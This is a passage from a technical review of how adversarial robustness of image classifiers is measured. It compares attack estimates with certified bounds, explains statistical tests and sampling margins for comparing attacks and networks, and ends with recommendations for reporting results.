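### Missed attacks and loose proofs

Measuring how much of the gap comes from loose proofs and how much from missed attacks requires the true robust accuracy, which Tjeng and colleagues computed for small MNIST networks. Loose proofs account for most of the gap on these networks at every ε, but the share due to missed attacks rises from about a sixth at ε = 0.1 to over two fifths at ε = 0.4. The attack was plain PGD, and a current ensemble of attacks would probably have missed fewer images.

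Exact distances show a similar weakness in the older Carlini–Wagner attack. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took ten MNIST images and a network with three layers of 24 neurons, and looked for the nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes. They started from an example found by the attack and repeatedly used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to check whether a closer one existed. This binary search determined the smallest distance to within 0.001, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

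Under ℓ∞, the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases on a normally trained network and in 81 on an adversarially trained one. In the finished cases, the nearest adversarial examples were on average 11.6% closer than those the attack had found, and in many cases 30% or 40% closer. Random steps before the attack hardly helped, but a small step towards the nearest example led gradient descent to it. The attack therefore missed the nearest examples because of where it started, even on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

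The same experiment proved that adversarial training had worked, at least on a tiny scale. In the 35 cases where the search finished on both networks, training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

For larger networks, evidence about the source of the gap is only indirect. An evaluator can strengthen the attack and the verifier in turn and see which bound moves. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) strengthened the verification side for an MNIST network. One verifier certified 22% of the images, while 48% withstood an attack. Adding a second, weaker verifier raised the certified share to 36%, so at least 14 of the 26 points in the original gap came from loose proofs. The weaker verifier certified 14% on its own, which means the two certified no images in common. In theory, the stronger verifier should also have certified the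 weaker one's images, but its computation often failed to converge.

BRONet's gap of 22.2 points probably also comes mostly from looseness in the certificate. Between ε = 36/255 and 108/255, certified accuracy falls by 29.5 points and the attack estimate by only 13.5. The certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the fastest rate the network allows in every direction, so it underestimates the safe distance wherever the margin shrinks more slowly. The attack probably accounts for less of the gap, since large attack ensembles have usually lowered AutoAttack's estimate by only a few tenths of a point on ordinary robust networks.

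### Networks trained for proofs and networks trained against attacks

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the points an attack finds, even if its robustness at other points cannot be proved. Certified training also penalises loose bounds. CC-IBP, the method that CC-Dist extends, trains on a mixture of the margins at an adversarial example and the lower bounds from IBP. In the two-neuron example, the worst margin is 1 and the bound is −7, so giving the bound a weight of 0.25 makes the mixed margin −1. Training then treats the image as misclassified and changes the network until the bound improves. CC-Dist also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture.

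De Palma's comparison of teachers and students isolates the effect of training, because both have the same architecture. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because branch and bound takes so long to run on the teachers.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack estimate | Certified, first 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
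| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

Certified accuracy exceeds the attack estimate in the last row, which is possible only because the two figures come from different sets of images.

At 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy is 23 points lower than the teacher's and its accuracy under attack is about 5 points lower, but its certified accuracy is 35.8%, compared with zero for the teacher. The attack results suggest that the teacher is more robust, but this is unproven. The teacher's certified accuracy is most likely zero because the proofs are loose. For its true robust accuracy to be that low, AutoAttack would have to have missed nearly every vulnerable image.

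The networks at the top of RobustBench are even further from certification. They have hundreds of millions of parameters, and verifiers already fail at the same ε on a seven-layer network trained in a similar way. Trying to certify the 4,162 images that De Palma's teacher still classifies correctly under AutoAttack could take up to 694 hours at 600 seconds each, and would probably produce almost no proofs. The interval for RobustBench's leading network therefore runs from close to zero to 73.59%. The best certified accuracy in the tables above at the same ε is about 35%, on networks whose ordinary accuracy is lower than the leading network's accuracy under attack.

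#### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition ranked thirteen verifiers on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems, many of them from control systems and other areas outside image recognition. α,β-CROWN came first in both 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck came second in 2026, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allows 100 seconds per image. These networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which made them easier to certify. The vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their perturbation budget is 1/255. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The difficulty of verifying a network thus depends on its training and the allowed perturbation as well as its size.

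Verifiers can also be wrong, so a certificate's reliability depends on the program that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One benchmark contains only problems with hidden adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding, so any claimed proof of robustness there probably indicates a bug. Brau and colleagues describe a flaw in the code of GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a budget where more than 1.58% of the images had adversarial examples, so some of the certificates were false.

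The competition organisers tightened their checks of adversarial examples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted examples slightly outside the allowed region, so one tool could prove an image robust while another found an adversarial example for it, and both would count as correct. An example must now satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example can't be used to overrule another tool's proof.

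### Dividing the work between attacks and proofs

Either an adversarial example or a certificate settles whether an image is robust, so attacks and certification can each skip the images that the other has settled. For BRONet-M at ε = 36/255, ordinary classification already provides the certificates. The network labels 8,110 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 6,990 of them. AutoAttack then runs on the remaining 1,120 and breaks 500, leaving 620. Without the certificates, it would also run its full sequence of attacks on the 6,990 certified images. These make up 92% of the images that survive, which take the most computation, and skipping them doesn't change the attack estimate.

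Attacks save even more time when the proofs are slow. The CC-Dist network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classifies 5,518 images correctly, and AutoAttack breaks 1,878 of them. If a verifier spent its full 600 seconds on each of those, it would spend 313 hours on images that cannot be certified. Running the attack first leaves the verifier only the other 3,640 images to check. It certifies 3,505 of them and leaves 135 undecided.

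Several tools in the 2026 competition work in this order. SuperSimple, which came ninth, runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, without branch and bound. Agate instead runs an attack and a verifier in parallel. An attack can also help find an exact distance. Carlini and colleagues started their search at the distance the attack had found, because each call to Reluplex was slow and a closer start meant fewer calls.

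Running a fast verifier before a slow one can likewise save time. Maleki and Adibi run the weaker verifier first and pass only the images it can't certify to the slower one. This cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72, although the first verifier certified only 14% of the images. When run alone, the slow verifier had probably spent much of its time on images where it failed to converge.

Some competition benchmarks leave out images that are easy to attack or easy to certify. For the vision transformers, the organisers removed nearly every image that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, and every image that a CROWN-like method could easily certify. A verifier's success rate on the remaining images is therefore not the network's certified accuracy.

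## How much a small difference means

Competing attacks on robust networks often differ by about 0.1 percentage points, or ten images in 10,000. That was the median gap between AutoAttack and the constraint relaxation attack (CR) on the 30 CIFAR-10 networks for which Pan and colleagues report both results. A ten-image gap can be good evidence that one attack is stronger than another on a given test set, but it is far too small to show that one network is more robust than another on new images. It also doesn't show whether the order would hold at another ε.

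### Comparing two attacks on the same images

On one WRN-28-10, AutoAttack left 67.73% accuracy and CR left 67.55%. If each attack had run on its own random sample of 10,000 images, this difference of 0.18 points would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.3 points. But both attacks ran on the same images, so the images on which they agree cancel out. Let *b* be the number of images that only CR breaks and *c* the number that only AutoAttack breaks. With *n* images, the difference and its approximate standard error are

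$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Here *b* = 18 and *c* = 0, which shrinks the margin to ±0.08 points. On a second WRN-28-10, *b* = 15 and *c* = 5, a difference of 0.10 ± 0.09 points.

With so few disputed images, an exact McNemar test is safer. If neither attack were stronger, each would be equally likely to succeed on any disputed image. A split as uneven as 18 to 0 would then occur once in 131,072 times, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time. The test needs both counts, not just the difference between them. A net lead of ten images is strong evidence if the split is 10 to 0, since chance would produce one that uneven 0.2% of the time, but very weak evidence if the split is 55 to 45, since chance would produce one at least that uneven 37% of the time.

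*ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, uses this test and corrects for making twelve comparisons. Without a correction, twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The study runs each attack with three seeds, which fix the attack's random choices, but calculates its intervals from the number of images. Repeating an attack adds no new images, so treating three runs on 700 images as 2,100 separate trials would make the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.7. *ARMOR++* takes a majority vote over the seeds, which is suitable for measuring how an attack typically performs but not for finding the tightest estimate of robustness.

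### Bad luck and systematic misses

AutoAttack may have missed the 18 images only because of its random choices. Pan and colleagues tested this by running AutoAttack on them with 100 different seeds. It failed on ten of the images in all 100 runs and broke the other eight in between 5% and 47% of runs.

How much a failed run reveals depends on the chance of success per run:

| Chance of success per run | Chance of surviving 20 runs | Chance of surviving 100 runs |
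|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

An image that breaks in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 restarts (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The eight images that broke had been missed by chance, and running more seeds would eventually have broken them.

For the other ten images, 100 failures make a success rate above 3% unlikely, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. That limit applies to a single image chosen in advance, and the limit that covers all 18 images at once is about 6%. The true rate could still be 1% or zero, but even at 1%, repeating AutoAttack would be a slow way to break the image, and using a different attack would be more practical. The failures are not evidence that the images are robust, because CR had already found an adversarial example for each of the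 ten.

Pan and colleagues report no similar rerun of CR, so CR may have broken some of the 18 images by luck. On the second network, they did not check whether more seeds would have let CR break the five images that only AutoAttack broke.

Their success rates give a rough estimate of how much AutoAttack's total varies between seeds. The average over all 18 images was 12.56%, so one more run would break 2.3 of them on average, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 images, or 0.013 points. Other borderline images would add to this, but the overall standard deviation is probably no more than a few hundredths of a point. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) ran AutoAttack three times on each of several robust networks and reports variances of 0.01 or less on two of them. A variance of 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of 0.1 points, as large as the gaps in question, but the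 estimate from the 18 images suggests that the reported figures are standard deviations. On that estimate, a lead of 0.18 points over AutoAttack is well outside seed variation, but a lead of 0.02 is not.

### Comparing two networks on new images

An attack estimate describes one fixed set of images, so a claim about new images has to allow for sampling error. If *p* is the measured accuracy on *n* randomly chosen images, the 95% margin is about

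$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Images | Margin at 60% accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 |

Small test sets are common. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for their ImageNet results, and Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 for every network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) runs 20 steps of PGD on 500 images and describes 500 as enough for statistically stable estimates. That is enough to show broad trends, the paper's stated aim, but too few to distinguish two networks whose accuracies differ by one percentage point.

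Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious margin that holds for any accuracy and sample size. The chance that the sample is off by *t* or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses it to justify measuring robust loss on 5,000 of about 60,000 training images, with an error of about 2 points (2.3 by the formula) at 99% confidence.

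Pairing also helps when two networks are tested on the same images, but less than it does for two attacks, because networks disagree on many more images. Suppose one network scores 60.5% and another 60.0% on 10,000 images. If they disagree on 400 images, split 225 to 175, the difference is 0.5 ± 0.4 points. If they disagree on 1,000, split 525 to 475, the difference is 0.5 ± 0.6 points, and it is uncertain which network would score higher on new images.

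Comparisons between training methods are subject to yet more variation, because training the same network again gives a different result. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points in robust accuracy across three runs with different seeds, which is several times the usual gap between two strong attacks.

#### The error that more images leave in place

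Sampling error can raise or lower an estimate of robust accuracy, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Vulnerable images that the attack misses can only raise the estimate, and testing more images doesn't reduce the share it misses. Suppose the true robust accuracy on new images is 58%, and the attack misses vulnerable images that make up another 2% of the total, so the estimate is about 60%. With 1,000 images, the 95% interval would typically run from about 57% to 63%. With a million, it would run from 59.9% to 60.1% and exclude the true value.

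The interval describes accuracy under that particular attack, and only its upper end also applies to true robust accuracy. An estimate of 60% on 10,000 images supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that true robust accuracy on new images is below 60.8%, but it gives no lower limit. *ARMOR++* reports a lower limit on what it calls adversarial reliability, defined as one minus the attack's success rate. That limit applies only to its own attack, and a stronger attack could push accuracy below it.

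#### A quarter of the test set and 40 steps

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, combines the two kinds of error. It uses only 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the set, leaves out FAB, and cuts the attack from 100 steps to 40. Its result is about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, which it attributes to borderline images that the weaker attack fails to break.

Its own results are less clear. Five of its seven CIFAR baselines also appear in the full-test results of Pan and colleagues, and the ordinary accuracies of these networks on the full test set are known:

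| Network | Ordinary accuracy, quarter | Ordinary accuracy, full | Robust accuracy, quarter | AutoAttack, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 93.68% | 74.1% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 93.4% | 93.25% | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 92.9% | 92.16% | 67.7% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 73.6% | 75.23% | 42.7% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 73.1% | 73.83% | 38.6% | 39.18% |

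The robust accuracies are on average only 0.1 points higher than AutoAttack's, and the last one is 0.6 points lower. Using fewer steps and fewer attacks can't explain a result below AutoAttack's, so the CIFAR-100 quarter must contain a higher proportion of vulnerable images than the full set. Both ordinary accuracies, measured without an attack, are also lower on that quarter, which supports this explanation. The harder sample therefore seems to have hidden some of the attack's weakness on CIFAR-100. Running the full AutoAttack on the same 2,500 images would have measured that weakness directly.

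The paper argues that the discrepancy does not affect its comparisons, because every network faces the same settings. This is largely true of the sampling error, but it is true of the attack's misses only if they are equally common on both networks. They may not be, because the defence contains an abrupt switching step that, by the paper's own account, obscures gradients. The smallest gain the paper reports, 0.4 points on the CIFAR-100 WRN-70-16, is a net ten images out of 2,500.

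### A million images

Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a test set of a million images. They started from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and removed images without content, such as icons, and placeholders for missing pictures. They then calculated each remaining image's local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how unusual the image is, and kept the million images closest to the median.

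The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack fails to change the network's original prediction, right or wrong. For the five leading ImageNet networks, relative robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on CC1M, and their ranking changed.

The number of images can't be the main cause of this gap, although Xie and colleagues present it as one between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. They also tested a random subset of CC1M, because AutoAttack would have needed months for the full set, and the accuracies were just as low. The kind of image is a better explanation. Many web photographs probably show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network's first prediction is a guess that a small perturbation can overturn. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and added a test on CLIP,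 a model that matches images with captions. Its accuracy fell from 73.74% to 21.16% at a budget of 1/255, but this is weak evidence of how the five ImageNet networks would do on suitable images.

The subset results show how much larger an attack's error can be than the sampling error:

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | Probability margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of two classifiers | 29.46% | 17.40% | 16.64% |
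| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 22.76% | 18.00% | 17.58% |
| Swin-B | 22.24% | 16.64% | 16.54% |
| Swin-L | 20.66% | 16.54% | 16.30% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 20.26% | 16.92% | 16.78% |

The mixed network leads by 6.7 points under PGD with cross-entropy, but it comes second under the probability margin attack and third under AutoAttack. With a million test images, the sampling margin at this accuracy is about ±0.07 points, so a PGD test of that size would have ranked the wrong network first, and the result would have looked very certain.

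The subset is too small to rank the other networks reliably. Xie and colleagues give its size as 10,000, but 44 of the 45 accuracies they report for it are multiples of 0.02%, which suggests 5,000. The margin of error would then be about ±1 point, and AutoAttack's results for all five networks are within 1.3 points of each other.

### Whether the order holds at another ε

Even an exact ranking at one budget may not hold at another. Scionis and colleagues ranked their networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places across those budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

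Counting places in the ranking exaggerates some of these changes. At the standard ℓ2 budget, three CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies of 70.4%, 70.3% and 70.1% under the study's largest ensemble, so the first and last differ by only three images out of 1,000. The pool also mixes networks trained against different norms, whose curves naturally have different shapes. Under ℓ∞, the study found only one pair of networks that changed order beyond the standard budget, which suggests most of the ℓ∞ changes occur at smaller budgets, where ordinary accuracy matters more.

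Other reversals are far too large to be noise. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations keeps 70.3% accuracy, while one trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together keeps 58.9%, but the second network is more accurate at larger budgets. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Risse and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was the best of four robust networks at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. They also prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second, so testing at a limited set of budgets cannot show which classifier is more robust in general.

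Training can also be tailored to a single budget ε. Risse and colleagues found two networks whose curves changed slope near the budget used in training, a possible sign that training had moved the decision boundary only just past that distance. Yet 12 of the 22 conference papers they surveyed from 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the usual reason for the standard budgets, that the true label stays the same, would justify other values equally well.

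#### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that requires no choice of ε. Their ensemble of minimum-norm attacks finds a distance $d_f(x)$ to an adversarial example for each image *x* and each network *f*. The defence frontier takes the largest of these distances for each image, as if the most robust network in the pool could answer every time. The Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, is the area under a network's robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier's. Since the area under a curve equals the average distance,

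$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_x d_f(x)}{\sum_x \max_g d_g(x)}$$

where *g* runs over all networks in the pool. Take two networks and four images, with distances in levels out of 255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Sum | DOI | Accuracy at 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network F | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 62% | 100% |
| Network G | 4 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 86% | 50% |
| Frontier | 9 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 58 | 100% | 100% |

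G has the higher DOI, although an attacker limited to 8 levels can fool G on half the images and F on none. G's higher score comes from distances that this attacker can never reach. Because DOI doesn't use a chosen ε, it gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance in the pool.

The same thing happens with real networks. The network trained on three norms has an ℓ2 DOI of 60.4%, slightly above the ℓ∞-trained network's 59.5%, but trails it by 11.4 points at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area doesn't show where along the curve a network is robust, and advise choosing by the perturbation sizes that matter for the application. Rankings also depend on the norm, and the network with the highest ℓ∞ DOI among the 20 for CIFAR-10 ranks only 16th under ℓ2.

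Adding a network to the pool can lower the other networks' DOIs but can't change their order, because they all share the same denominator. The choice of attacks can change the order. The ensembles contain only gradient attacks, so a network that masks gradients would get inflated distances and a high score. The DOI also isn't an upper bound, unlike an attack estimate. When the ensemble grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, one network's ℓ0 score rose from 60.8% to 64.6%, because the frontier's distances shrank more than the network's own. Still, six of the eight rankings stayed the same at every ensemble size.

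### What an evaluator should report

A robustness figure is much more useful if other people can pair it with their own results. That requires the following:

- the exact images, how the evaluator chose them, the norm and ε
- the outcome for each image, ideally with the adversarial examples
- the attacks, steps and number of seeds, and whether the figure is an average over seeds or counts every image that any seed broke
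- for two attacks or two networks, the number of images on which each did better, and the same number of seeds for both
- a sampling interval, described as an interval for accuracy under that attack
- accuracy at several budgets, or the whole curve, beside any single score

For example, the sampling interval for CR's result on the first WRN-28-10 gives 95% confidence that true robust accuracy on new images from the same source is below 68.3%.
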